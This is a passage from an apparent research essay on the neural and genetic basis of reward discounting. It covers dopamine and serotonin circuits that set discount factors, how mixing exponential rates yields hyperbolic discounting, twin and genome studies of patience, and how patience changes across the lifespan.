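Serotonin neurons may instead carry the result of discounting without controlling it. *Serotonin predictively encodes value* (Harkin, Grossman and colleagues, 2023 preprint; published in *Nature* in 2025) argues that these neurons encode V, the expected discounted future reward in temporal-difference learning, mixed with V's rate of change.

The rate of change matters because serotonin neurons adapt, meaning that their response to a steady input fades. Suppose a tone tells a mouse that water will arrive in two seconds. V jumps at the tone, climbs as the water gets closer and falls as the mouse drinks. Adaptation exaggerates the sudden changes, so the neurons fire in a burst at the tone and dip below their usual rate while the mouse drinks. This also explains why serotonin neurons respond to punishments as well as rewards, since the end of a punishment suddenly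 improves the animal's prospects. Harkin and colleagues compared their model with quantitative versions of rival theories, and theirs usually predicted the recorded activity several times better than the closest alternative.

In this account, the brain has already applied γ by the time the signal reaches the serotonin neurons. Activating them might make the near future look better than it is, and a mouse that expects more reward would wait longer even if its γ stayed the same. Harkin and colleagues leave open what the rest of the brain does with the signal, so this is only one way to reconcile their account with the waiting experiments. A human study also suggests that the dorsal raphe nucleus does not have a purely discounting role. In *Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy*, Priestley, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2026) found that activity in this region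 marked the points where people changed which opportunities they pursued as the average opportunity got better or worse.

Richard Naud, one of the serotonin researchers, thinks that perturbing reward signals in a machine has many effects that perturbing them in a brain doesn't (McFadden, *uOttawa-led research team deciphering what serotonin is saying inside our brains*). That would suggest that brains have some buffering that current machines lack, but the remark comes from a press article, and the recordings don't test his claim.

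### A dopamine circuit that discounts

The dopamine system contains a more literal candidate for γ. A leading theory holds that dopamine neurons signal the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(next) − V(current). Any circuit that computes this error has to subtract an earlier prediction from a later one, and γ is the relative weight it gives the later one.

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for this subtraction in mice. They first paired an odour with artificial stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. Over days of training, D1 neurons there responded more and more strongly to the odour, much as a learned value V should. Dopamine neurons also began to respond to it, and their activity dipped when the expected stimulation didn't come. These changes were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected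 drop of water.

Campbell and colleagues then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in mice without this training, using seven patterns of light that included steady trains of pulses and upward and downward ramps. Dopamine activity jumped when a steady train began and dropped when it ended, as though the circuit were computing the change in V. During the longer trains, dopamine activity settled slightly below its normal level, and further below when the stimulation was stronger.

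Discounting predicts that lower plateau. Suppose V stays at 10 and no reward arrives. With γ = 1 the error is 10 − 10 = 0, but with γ = 0.9 it is 9 − 10 = −1. A circuit that measured only change would have returned to its normal level.

A two-phase filter describes the whole transformation from D1 activity to dopamine neuron response. A brief burst of D1 activity first excites the dopamine neurons, peaking after 50 to 100 milliseconds, and then inhibits them. The response to a longer pattern is roughly the sum of the responses to its individual moments. If the total excitation and inhibition were equal, steady input would produce no lasting response and γ would be 1. In the mice, the inhibition was larger, so γ was below 1.

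Campbell and colleagues fitted the filter to the activity of 55 dopamine neurons. Its parameter σ acts as a discount rate, which gives a discount factor of γ = e^(−σ). They estimated γ at 0.53 per second, so a reward loses almost half its value with each second of delay. The filter predicted the data less well when they fixed γ at 1.

This filter is probably the closest thing to a physical γ yet found in a brain. It was already present in mice that had not learned the task, so it looks like a built-in parameter. But Campbell and colleagues didn't test whether altering the balance between the two phases would make the mice more patient, and they say that linking the filter to choices will take further experiments.

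### Two nearly equal quantities

If this kind of circuit had a long horizon, it would be fragile. A simplified version compares the current value with the value a tenth of a second earlier. It multiplies the current value by P, the size of the positive phase, and subtracts the earlier value multiplied by N, the size of the negative phase. It therefore discounts by a factor of P/N every tenth of a second. The table shows how closely P must match N for a given horizon, and what happens if P then grows by 1%.

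| Intended horizon | P as a percentage of N | Horizon after P grows by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 s (γ = 0.53 per second) | 93.8% | 1.9 s |
| 5 s | 98.0% | 10 s |
| 10 s | 99.0% | 34 minutes |
| 1 minute | 99.8% | no finite horizon, because γ exceeds 1 |

A 1% error does little harm at the horizon Campbell and colleagues measured, but it lengthens a ten-second horizon about 200-fold. As with the gain of 0.99 discussed earlier, a brain probably couldn't rely on such a close match unless something constantly corrected it.

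The danger comes from changing one phase without the other. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the excitation and inhibition travel by different routes from the striatum to the dopamine neurons, so a gene or drug could plausibly strengthen one route alone. Strengthening both by the same percentage would leave P/N, and so γ, unchanged. This is an exception to the general rule that global changes are harder to buffer than local ones.

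The fragility also depends on the time between the two values that the circuit compares. If they were ten seconds apart instead of a tenth of a second, a ten-second horizon would need P to be 37% of N, and a 1% error in P would change the horizon by about 1%. An engineer who wanted a far-sighted system could avoid the problem by having it compare predictions further apart in time.

### Many discount factors

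The 0.53 figure comes from the average activity of a group of neurons. Masset, Tano and colleagues (*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, 2025) examined dopamine neurons one at a time. They taught eight mice that each of four odours predicted water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds), then measured how strongly each of 50 neurons responded to each odour. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while in others the response fell gradually as the delay increased.

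The neurons' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward's value halves in 0.7 seconds at one standard deviation below the average (0.35) and in 2.7 seconds at one above (0.77). An exponential curve generally fitted individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one.

A neuron's discount factor seems to be a fairly stable property of the cell. Masset and colleagues also recorded 43 neurons in a second task, in which mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward, and the discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. But they found no correlation between a neuron's discount factor and how the mouse licked in anticipation of water, their measure of the animal's own discounting. Perhaps behaviour depends on the whole population of dopamine neurons, of which they sampled only a handful per mouse. These discount factors may also have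 little to do with how patiently a mouse behaves.

An agent that learns value estimates with several discount factors can tell a small, near reward from a large, distant one even when one factor values them equally. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 81 now and a reward of 100 in two steps are both worth 81, but with γ = 0.5 they are worth 81 and 25. Masset and colleagues trained artificial agents that made this distinction. Such an agent can also become more or less far-sighted by changing how much weight it gives each estimate, without changing any γ. Its horizon then depends on the weights too, so an error in them could shift it.

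Discounting also varies between brain regions. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine release in three parts of the rat striatum after tones that signalled possible food in 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. Release fell most steeply with longer delays in the dorsolateral striatum, which contributes to brief movements, and least steeply in the ventral striatum, which helps to sustain longer efforts. The dorsolateral striatum also tracked past rewards over the shortest period, and the ventral striatum over the longest. They also built a neural network with three parts, whose time constants they set to 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds rather than measuring them in rats. The network reproduced the main regional differences in a related experiment.

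Estimates from different laboratories don't yet agree. Campbell and colleagues found γ slightly closer to 1 in the dorsal striatum than in the nucleus accumbens, the reverse of Mohebi's ordering, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also cite Sousa and colleagues' (2025) estimate of about 0.9 per second. Raising γ from 0.53 to 0.9 lengthens the half-value delay sixfold, from 1.1 seconds to 6.6.

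### How a mixture becomes hyperbolic

Masset and colleagues suggest that combining many exponential curves could explain why whole animals discount roughly hyperbolically. The combined curve is exactly hyperbolic if the neurons' discount rates follow an exponential distribution, in which higher rates are progressively rarer.

Let r be one neuron's discount rate, so that the neuron values a reward of 1 after a delay t at e^(−rt). Let k be the average rate. The density of neurons at each rate is then (1/k)e^(−r/k), and the average value across all of them is

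∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−r/k) e^(−rt) dr

= (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−r(1/k + t)) dr

= (1/k) / (1/k + t)

= 1/(1 + kt)

This is Mazur's hyperbolic curve, with k equal to the average of the neurons' discount rates. The curve falls quickly at first because neurons with high discount rates soon contribute almost nothing, then more slowly because most of the remaining value comes from neurons with low rates.

The recorded neurons only roughly fit the assumption that discount rates are exponentially distributed. With an average γ of 0.56 per second, that distribution implies a standard deviation of 0.27 in γ, but Masset and colleagues found 0.21. A narrower spread of rates would make the combined curve somewhat closer to an exponential.

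Averaging across neurons limits the effect of a change to any one of them, at least over short delays. If an animal's valuation were the plain average of 50 neurons and one of them stopped discounting altogether, the half-value delay would grow by only about 4%. With thousands of neurons, the effect would be too small to notice.

The protection fails over long delays. At 50 times the usual half-value delay, the average would normally fall to about 2% of the full reward, but the neuron that doesn't discount adds another 2%, doubling it. At 1,000 times the usual half-value delay, that neuron makes the average about 21 times as large as it would otherwise be. An AI that averaged many discount rates could therefore look short-sighted in every test with short delays, while a single far-sighted component largely determined how much it valued the distant future.

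Averaging does not protect against a change shared by every neuron, as in the earlier model of buffering. If something multiplies all the rates by c, their average becomes ck and the curve becomes 1/(1 + ckt). Masset and colleagues suggest that genes or development could bias the whole distribution and make an animal impulsive or excessively patient.

A shared error in the two-phase filter could be worse. In the simplified circuit above, strengthening every neuron's positive phase by 1% subtracts about 0.1 per second from every discount rate. If the rates are exponentially distributed, an average γ of 0.56 implies an average rate of roughly 0.8 per second, and about one neuron in eight would have a γ above 1 after the change.

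### From seconds to months

These mouse neurons have much shorter time horizons than people do. With γ = 0.53 per second, a reward loses half its value in about 1.1 seconds. For a person with k = 0.01 per day, this takes 100 days, about eight million times longer.

Mixing discount rates doesn't close the gap. Under a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.8 per second, $100 in 100 days is still worth only about 0.0015 cents. Even with the 1,000-second time constant in the model by Mohebi and colleagues, a delay of under 12 minutes would halve a reward's value.

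Part of the gap may exist because the experiments used delays of 12 seconds or less. A neuron with a half-value delay of one hour would respond only about 0.2% less to the longest delay in the odour task than to the shortest, so the task couldn't distinguish it from a neuron with a half-value delay of a year. But most of the recorded neurons clearly discounted within seconds, and it would be surprising if human dopamine neurons discounted millions of times more slowly.

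Mohebi and colleagues suggest that the brain might discount by a fixed factor at each change of situation rather than each second, which could do more to bridge the gap. With a factor of 0.9, a circuit that passes through ten situations a second keeps only 35% of a reward's value after one second, while one that changes situation once every ten seconds keeps 99%. With the same factor, someone who thought of the next 100 days as about seven fortnights could halve a reward's value over that time.

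A horizon of this kind would tolerate small errors. Raising the factor by 1%, from 0.9 to 0.909, lengthens the half-value delay by only about 10%. But the horizon would depend heavily on how the brain divides up the future. A person who thought in months would have a half-value delay about twice as long as one who thought in fortnights. People presumably learn much of how they divide up the future from calendars, paydays and school terms.

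Alternatively, dopamine neurons may respond to the promise of money as a good event in the present, as they respond to an odour that predicts water. Planning and knowledge about money would then determine how good the promise is, and the fast circuit would handle only the next few seconds. A drug or gene that halved the horizon of every dopamine neuron might barely affect whether someone chose $60 today or $100 in 100 days. If people instead value imagined futures through the same fast circuit, the effect could be large. These recordings can't distinguish the two possibilities, because no animal in them had to choose between rewards days apart.

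## Twin and genome studies

Researchers can look for genetic differences that go with patience in choices between rewards weeks or months apart. If one or two common variants made people much more or less patient, patience would probably depend on something like a single adjustable parameter. Researchers have found no such variants, but this is weaker evidence for robust time horizons than it first appears.

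### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any extra similarity between identical twins should come from genes.

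In the simplest version of the method, heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. Suppose these correlations are 0.5 and 0.3 for discount rates. Genes then account for 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 40% of the variation, and family environment accounts for 0.5 − 0.4 = 10%. The remaining 50% comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

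Heritability doesn't measure how strongly patience responds to a brain parameter. Suppose a 1% change in one parameter changes k by 5%, and genes make that parameter vary by about 2% between people. These genetic differences then make k vary by about 10%. If a 1% change in a second parameter changes k by only 0.5%, but genes make that parameter vary by about 20%, k also varies by about 10%. Both parameters contribute equally to heritability, although patience is ten times more sensitive to the first.

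### Twin estimates

*Impulsive delayed reward discounting as a genetically-influenced target for drug abuse prevention* (Gray and MacKillop, 2015) reviewed four twin studies of adolescents. *Heritability of time preference* (Hübler, 2017) analysed about 3,000 German twins who rated their own patience from 0 to 10.

| Age | Measure | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Discounting task | 30% |
| 14 | Discounting task | 51% |
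| 16 | k | 35% |
| 16 | Area under the discounting curve | 46% |
| 17 | Two discounting measures | 47–51% |
| 18 | k | 55% |
| 18 | Area under the discounting curve | 62% |
| 10–25 | Self-rated patience | 23% |

*The genetics of impulsivity* (Anokhin, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reports the figures for ages 16 and 18. The area under the curve summarises how much value a delayed reward keeps, without assuming a hyperbolic curve. At each age, both measures used the same answers, so the choice of measure alone changed the heritability estimate by 7 to 11 percentage points.

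Gray and MacKillop suggest that heritability rises in later adolescence because the prefrontal cortex is still maturing. But *The genetics of impulsivity* included only 134 identical and 142 fraternal pairs, so estimates from the simple formula above have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The rise from 35% to 55% may therefore be mostly chance. A rise in heritability also wouldn't show whether the average teenager becomes more patient with age.

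Among the German twins, the correlation was 0.24 for identical pairs and about zero for fraternal pairs. If genetic effects simply added up, the fraternal correlation should have been about 0.12. Hübler attributes the shortfall to dominance, where one version of a gene masks another. Identical twins might also influence each other more than fraternal twins do, or receive more similar treatment, and either would inflate the estimate of genetic influence.

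Genes probably account for between a quarter and a half of the variation in measured patience, and perhaps more in late adolescence. Hübler also cites a Swedish study that attributes about a third of the variation in saving to genes.

### Eleven regions of the genome

Twin studies can't identify the genes involved. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test millions of places where people's DNA differs and check whether people with more copies of one variant discount faster on average. With so many tests, some results will look impressive by chance, so the usual standard is a P value below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

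Thorpe and colleagues tested about 14 million variants in 134,935 customers of the genetics company 23andMe, all of European ancestry, who had completed the Monetary Choice Questionnaire online. Variants in 11 regions met the standard. Common variants across the genome together accounted for 9.85% of the variation in the logarithm of k.

This is far below the twin estimates for several reasons. The method largely misses rare variants, and it leaves out dominance and interactions between genes, both of which make identical twins more alike. The twin estimates may also be too high if identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins do. The two kinds of study also tested people of different ages with different tasks. It isn't clear how much each of these matters for patience.

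An earlier, smaller study by Sanchez-Roige, Fontanillas and colleagues (2018), *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting in 23,217 adult research participants*, linked delay discounting to a variant in a single gene, GPM6B (P = 2.40 × 10⁻⁸). GPM6B has links to serotonin regulation, as Fieder and Huber (2026) point out in *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting*, so the finding would have fitted Doya's proposal that serotonin sets γ.

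The GPM6B finding didn't replicate in the larger study (P = 0.053), even though that study's sample included people from the earlier one. Thorpe and colleagues think the original result may have been a false positive. But they note that mice without the gene behave differently on tests related to impulsivity, so it may still have some role.

### The size of the strongest effect

The strongest result in the larger study was a variant on chromosome 6 with P = 8.60 × 10⁻¹⁵. A P value this small means that the estimated effect is about 7.76 times its standard error, a ratio called z. In a large sample of N people, a single variant with a small effect explains roughly z²/N of the variation:

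7.76² / 134,935 ≈ 60.2 / 134,935 ≈ 0.00045, or 0.045%

If the two versions of the variant are equally common and one standard deviation in patience is an eightfold difference in k, each copy of the less patient version raises k by about 6%. If someone with no copies has a half-value delay of 190 days, an otherwise identical person with two copies has one of about 168 days.

Every other variant in the study explains less than this one, so it would take at least 220 independent variants to account for the 9.85%. The true number is probably in the thousands, since most must be far weaker. The strongest variants from all 11 regions together explain at most 0.5% of the variation.

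The study was large enough that it would usually have detected a common variant that explained 0.03% of the variation, and one that explained 1% would have had a z-score of about 37. This is good evidence that no common variant has a large effect on patience in people of European ancestry.

### Dopamine genes

Before genome-wide studies became practical, researchers tested a few genes they already suspected, mostly ones involved in dopamine. Gray and MacKillop found the results inconsistent. For example, four studies of COMT, which codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, linked one version of the gene to steeper discounting in adults. A fifth linked the opposite version to steeper discounting in young adults, and a sixth found no association.

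These studies were far too small, so most of their positive results were probably due to chance. The studies of DRD4, a dopamine receptor gene, had between 68 and 546 participants. Even with 546, a variant has to explain about 0.7% of the variation to reach P = 0.05, which is about 16 times as much as the chromosome 6 variant explains.

Thorpe and colleagues divided the genome into 2,495 blocks and looked for blocks where genetic effects on discounting correlated with effects on another trait. In the block containing DRD2 (the gene for the dopamine D2 receptor) and three neighbouring genes, variants associated with steeper discounting also tended to be associated with a higher risk of addiction. But this block is not one of the 11 regions with a significant effect on discounting, so the result doesn't show that patience is sensitive to D2 receptors.

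### Children and rats

Deng, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Genome‐Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children*, studied 5,548 American children aged about 10. They estimated that common variants account for 20% of the variation in discounting, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the true figure could easily match the adult one. No variant reached genome-wide significance. The sample was too small to detect effects as weak as those in adults, but it would almost certainly have detected a common variant explaining 1% of the variation.

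Deng and colleagues also gave each child a polygenic score, which is a sum of a person's genetic variants, each weighted by its estimated effect in an earlier study. Scores based on the adult study explained only about 0.4% of the variation in the children's discounting. The scores are imprecise and the children's answers are noisy, so this low figure doesn't show that different genes matter in childhood.

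Laboratory rats live similar lives, which makes them a useful comparison with humans. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting in Heterogeneous Stock rats* (Lara, Chitre and colleagues, 2024) analysed 629 rats from a population bred by crossing eight inbred strains. The rats chose between a smaller amount of sugar water immediately and a fixed larger amount after a delay of up to 24 seconds. The heritability of their choices was 18% or 19%, depending on the summary measure. The paper also cites estimates of 40% and 50% from comparisons of inbred strains, each of which is nearly uniform genetically. Heritability therefore depends on which animals researchers compare as well as on how brains work.

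Two regions stood out in the rats, each containing one gene. By the same calculation as before, the strongest variant, in Slc35f1, explains about 3.6% of the variation, or 80 times as much as the strongest human variant. This is almost certainly an overestimate, because in such a small study a variant could stand out only if it appeared to explain more than 3%.

Lara and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting the second gene, Adgrl3, did not change discounting. The gene's association with discounting may be a false positive, as it met only the more lenient of their two thresholds. Alternatively, the animals may have compensated for the missing gene as they developed, much as the nerve cells discussed earlier can restore their own activity.

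Other experiments they cite loosely fit the idea of compensation. Animals without the dopamine D4 receptor also discounted normally, but using a virus to reduce D2 receptors in one region of the midbrain steepened discounting. A brain that has lacked a receptor throughout life has had more time to adjust than one that loses some receptors later. But these experiments altered different genes, so the difference in results might have nothing to do with timing.

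### Education and intelligence

Many genetic variants that affect discounting also affect other traits. Geneticists measure this overlap with a genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the genetic effects on two traits are correlated. Thorpe and colleagues found negative genetic correlations between steeper discounting and education (−0.57), household income (−0.43), intelligence (−0.39) and executive function (−0.16), which includes holding a goal in mind and resisting distraction.

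The correlation with education has at least three possible explanations. Patience may help people stay in school, schooling may make people more patient, or some variants may affect both through intelligence or family income. Genetic scores for steeper discounting were also associated with lower rates of myopia in hospital records. This makes sense if the scores partly track years of schooling, which makes myopia more likely, but it would be odd if they measured only impatience.

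Thorpe and colleagues tried to isolate the genetic effects specific to discounting by statistically removing those it shares with education, intelligence and executive function. No region then met the usual standard, though 7 of the 11 met a much looser one. Of 70 genetic correlations with other traits, 19 persisted. The table shows some of the changes.

| Trait | Genetic correlation with discounting | After removing education, intelligence and executive function |
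|---|---|---|
| Not planning ahead | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Acting without premeditation | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Starting to smoke | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Body mass index | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Major depression | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| ADHD | 0.33 | not significant |

Genes seem to affect patience partly through something other than education and general mental ability. The correlation with acting without premeditation barely fell, as one would expect if the remaining genetic effects concern the future. But the procedure may remove too much, because if patience keeps people in school, some of the genetic effects on education work through patience. It may also remove too little, because Thorpe and colleagues did not subtract genetic effects on income.

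*Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* (Rabinowitz, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for income directly, using many of the same children as Deng and colleagues. Among 4,972 children of European ancestry, the adult discounting score still predicted discounting after the adjustment, but explained only 0.3% to 0.5% of the variation. It did not significantly predict discounting in children of African or mixed American ancestry. Those groups were smaller, and scores built from European data usually work less well in other populations.

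Part of this association may come from how carefully children answer. When Rabinowitz and colleagues kept only the 2,935 children whose answers were completely orderly, the estimated effect of the discounting score on k fell by about a third and was no longer significant. The estimated effect of a genetic score for education fell almost to zero. Some variants that appear to affect patience may instead affect attention to a long, repetitive task.

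Fieder and Huber report a much larger effect, possibly because the discounting score they used already contained information about education. In a sample of 5,693 people from Wisconsin, mostly born in the late 1930s, the score explained about 4.5% of the variation in years of education. The Wisconsin project built some of its scores by pooling results from several traits, and the discounting score shared 79% of its variance with the education score, compared with under 3% for the scores that Rabinowitz and colleagues used.

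### What many small effects imply

The genetic evidence counts against one simple form of fragility, in which a common difference in a single gene makes some people far more patient than others. But thousands of genes could all affect the same parameter, so the evidence doesn't show that patience depends on thousands of separate mechanisms or that changing any one mechanism would hardly matter.

A genome study could find many tiny effects on a time horizon that is still fragile. In the dopamine circuit that Campbell and colleagues studied, the balance between an excitatory and an inhibitory phase sets the discount factor. If 1,000 genes each altered the strength of the excitatory phase by 0.01%, each gene would change a ten-second horizon by only about 1% in the simplified version of that circuit. But strengthening the excitatory phase by 1%, as in the earlier example, would lengthen the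 same horizon about 200-fold.

There is little sign that the genes for human patience converge in this way. Thorpe and colleagues identified 93 candidate genes, partly by using maps of how DNA folds in different kinds of brain cell. Dopamine neurons from the midbrain supplied about a quarter of the gene links from these maps, no more than neurons from the cortex did. Still, genes active in many kinds of cell could affect a single circuit more than others, so this is weak evidence against convergence. (Genes could also act through the innate Steering Subsystem, so heritable patience doesn't by itself refute Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch.)

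Natural selection may also prevent studies of common variants from detecting the most sensitive parameters. A mutation that made people ten times more or less patient would stay rare if it led them to raise fewer children.

Changing a single gene can have a large effect on patience in animals. In *Impaired Decision Making and Loss of Inhibitory-Control in a Rat Model*, rats with a mutated gene that causes a form of Huntington's disease shifted away from delayed rewards more sharply than ordinary rats did. But this mutation disrupts much of the brain, so it is closer to a global change than to an adjustment of a single parameter.

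Genetic effects that act through schooling or income further complicate the inference. A variant that helps a child read might make the adult more patient by leading to a better job and some savings. This would be evidence that learning and circumstances affect patience, which favours the view that patience has several sources. It would not be evidence about how patience responds to changes in a parameter like γ, because the variant would not have changed such a parameter.

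A single dial for patience would have been much more plausible if a few variants had each explained several percent of the variation, in both children and adults, and had kept their effects after researchers controlled for education and intelligence. The studies of common variants found nothing like this. Rare mutations that drastically changed patience but left other abilities intact would have been even better evidence, but these studies couldn't have detected them.

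Genetics could still help to estimate how sensitive patience is to a candidate parameter if researchers measured both in the same people. Suppose some variants raise the parameter by 1% and others by 2%, and the second group changes patience about twice as much. The slope of that relationship would estimate the sensitivity, provided the variants didn't affect patience in other ways. The balance in Campbell's dopamine circuit would be an obvious candidate, but measuring it required stimulating neurons in mice with light.

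## How patience changes over a lifetime

Patience seems to rise in childhood and then change rather little on average, although individual scores vary a lot from one test to the next. The childhood rise suggests that patience does not depend on a fixed built-in parameter alone. A person's genes stay the same throughout life, but the brain matures, and people learn, earn and save, all of which could affect patience.

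### From childhood to early adulthood

Teenagers tend to discount less steeply than younger children, but studies disagree about how much less. In *Adolescent impatience decreases with increased frontostriatal connectivity* (van den Bos, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015), 50 people aged 8 to 25 chose between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones, and each received the money from one choice. The delay at which a reward lost half its value ranged from about 5 days to 500 across participants. Age accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in the logarithm of the discount rate, k, and k fell mostly in early adolescence.

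When a study compares people of different ages at one time, other differences between the age groups can look like effects of age. Longitudinal studies reduce this problem by testing the same people repeatedly. Achterberg, Peper and colleagues (2016), in *Frontostriatal white matter integrity predicts development of delay of gratification*, tested 192 people aged 8 to 26 twice, two years apart, with hypothetical choices involving €10. They measured patience by the area under the discounting curve, which is 0 for someone who gives delayed money no value and 1 for someone who doesn't discount at all. The average rose from 0.42 to 0.47, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Age accounted for only about 4% of the variation at each test.

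Achterberg and colleagues conclude that patience peaks in late adolescence. The evidence for a decline after that is weak, because only 21 of their participants were young adults. A curved trend also fitted their data better than a straight line on only one of two standard measures of fit, and worse on the other.

Dali, Poulton and colleagues (2025) found even less change in a larger study, *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood*, which followed 1,668 people in four European countries with the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. The average logarithm of k corresponds to a half-value delay of about 106 days at age 14, 105 days at 16 and 19, and 132 days at 22. They found no significant average trend. Even if the change is real, k fell by only about 20% in eight years, while people one standard deviation apart differed in k more than fourfold.

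Earlier longitudinal studies also disagree. *Longitudinal Associations Among Socioeconomic Status, Delay Discounting, and Substance Use in Adolescence* cites one that followed people aged 9 to 23 for ten years and found that discounting fell before levelling off in late adolescence. Two others, which began when participants were 13 to 15, found little change. The different starting ages might explain most of the disagreement. If patience grows mainly before 15, as van den Bos and colleagues' results suggest, a study that begins at 14 will miss most of the growth.

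The trend also depends on the task and on who takes part. In *Temporal reward discounting in children, adolescents, and emerging adults* (Scheres, Tontsch and colleagues, 2014), participants had to sit through the delays, and adolescents waited for the larger reward more often than children or 18- and 19-year-olds did. In *Age and educational track influence adolescent discounting of delayed rewards* (Lee, de Groot and colleagues, 2013), 622 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 17 chose between €50 later and less money now. Older pupils were more willing to wait, but how much more depended on their educational track.

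Children's noisy answers make the early part of the trend hard to measure. In the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, the large American project whose data Sloan and colleagues analysed, about two-thirds of the children with disorderly answers had only one irregularity. Children with orderly answers looked more patient by the area under the curve, but less patient by the discount rate k. A child who learns to answer more consistently could therefore seem to become more or less patient, depending on the measure.

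### Adulthood and old age

Patience seems to change very little across adulthood, on average. The meta-analysis *Aging and Economic Preferences* combined 125 estimates and found a correlation of −0.04 between age and time preference, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to −0.01. At that correlation, age would account for less than 0.2% of the variation in time preference, and the effect fell within the meta-analysis's range for practical equivalence to zero.

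A correlation this small can hide a U-shaped trend. If people discount equally steeply at 20 and 70 but less steeply at 45, the correlation between age and discounting can be zero. *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting* (Lu, Lu and Lu, 2022) reports a U-shape among 242 Chinese participants. *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age* reports a similar pattern across five age groups, but the only statistically reliable difference between any two groups was that the oldest discounted more steeply than the middle-aged.

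Both studies compared different people at each age, so the U-shape may partly reflect when they were born. Older and younger Chinese participants, for example, grew up in very different economies. The meta-analysis makes a large, steady rise or fall in patience across adulthood unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest decline late in life.

### How stable individuals are

Average patience can stay the same while some people become more patient and others less. Researchers therefore test the same people twice and calculate a retest correlation, which is close to 1 if people keep their positions relative to one another.

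*Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* reports a correlation of 0.51 for the Monetary Choice Questionnaire among 97 people. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reports correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 between pairs of three sessions, and Achterberg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 over two years. The review *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* reports that discounting of money is about as stable over a year as personality traits.

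Individual scores can still change a lot. With a retest correlation of r, the standard deviation of the change between two tests is √(2(1 − r)) times the spread between people. For r = 0.51, that factor is 0.99. Given the spread that Dali and colleagues found, a person's measured k would typically rise or fall about fourfold between tests.

Much of that change is probably measurement error or a passing mood. In the three-session study, scores from the first and third sessions matched about as closely as scores from consecutive sessions, and the two-year correlation was no lower than the others. If people's underlying patience drifted steadily, their scores would match less closely as the time between tests grew. A fourfold change in one person's score is therefore weak evidence that their time horizon is fragile.

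Individuals can also keep their rank in patience while the average shifts. *Isolating the delay component of impulsive choice in adolescent rats* reports that the first scores of 29 rats accounted for 76% of the variation in their second scores, even though the rats had become less patient on average. A high retest correlation therefore doesn't show that whatever controls patience has stayed the same, because it may have changed by a similar amount in every animal.

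### What could keep patience stable

At least three things could keep a person's patience stable. It might depend on a brain parameter that rarely changes, perhaps because genes help to set it. It might depend on circumstances that rarely change, such as income and family life. Or the active compensation described earlier might restore it after a disturbance. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it alone accounted for the stability.

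| What keeps patience stable | Effect of a lasting rise in income | Effect of a lasting change to the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed parameter | Little change | Lasting change |
| Stable circumstances | Lasting change | Little change |
| Self-correction | Change that fades | Change that fades |

Time horizons would be fragile only if the lasting change in the top row were also large. To find out, researchers would have to disturb people's patience and then measure it several times.

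Two measurements aren't enough to detect self-correction, because noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose someone scores two standard deviations above average and the retest correlation is 0.5. Their next score should be about one standard deviation above average even if nothing has changed, since an extreme score usually contains some luck. A third score should also be about one standard deviation above average if luck is the whole explanation, but lower if the person is gradually returning to normal.

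The existing studies contain only hints. In Dali and colleagues' sample, the share of daily smokers rose from 2% at age 14 to 20% at age 22. Nicotine affects dopamine, among other things, yet increases in smoking did not predict changes in discounting. This might mean that discounting is robust, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

Sloan and colleagues found that a family history of psychiatric problems accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in children's discounting, and that social and demographic factors such as household income mattered more. Parents' income and education often stay much the same for years, so they could help keep a child's patience stable. But parents pass on both genes and circumstances, so these findings don't distinguish between the first two explanations.

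### Connections between the striatum and the prefrontal cortex

A popular explanation for growing patience is that connections between the striatum and the prefrontal cortex mature. The striatum helps value rewards, and the prefrontal cortex helps people pursue goals and resist temptation. The connections are bundles of nerve fibres called white matter, which scanners can trace because water moves more easily along the fibres than across them.

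Van den Bos and colleagues found that people with a stronger connection between the striatum and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex discounted later rewards less steeply (r = −0.47). When these people chose the later reward, greater activity in the prefrontal region went with lower activity in the striatum. Older participants reported thinking more about the future, but they were no less drawn to immediate pleasure. Van den Bos and colleagues therefore think patience grows mainly because the prefrontal cortex gets better at guiding choices towards future goals. This seems plausible, but a study that scanned 50 people once can't show that the change in the brain came before the change in patience.

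Achterberg and colleagues found that a measure of these fibres at the first visit predicted patience two years later, even after controlling for patience at the first visit. Initial patience did not predict the later state of the fibres, and white matter elsewhere in the brain did not predict later patience. However, the fibre measure accounted for only 1.7% of the variation in later patience, while the whole model accounted for 32%.

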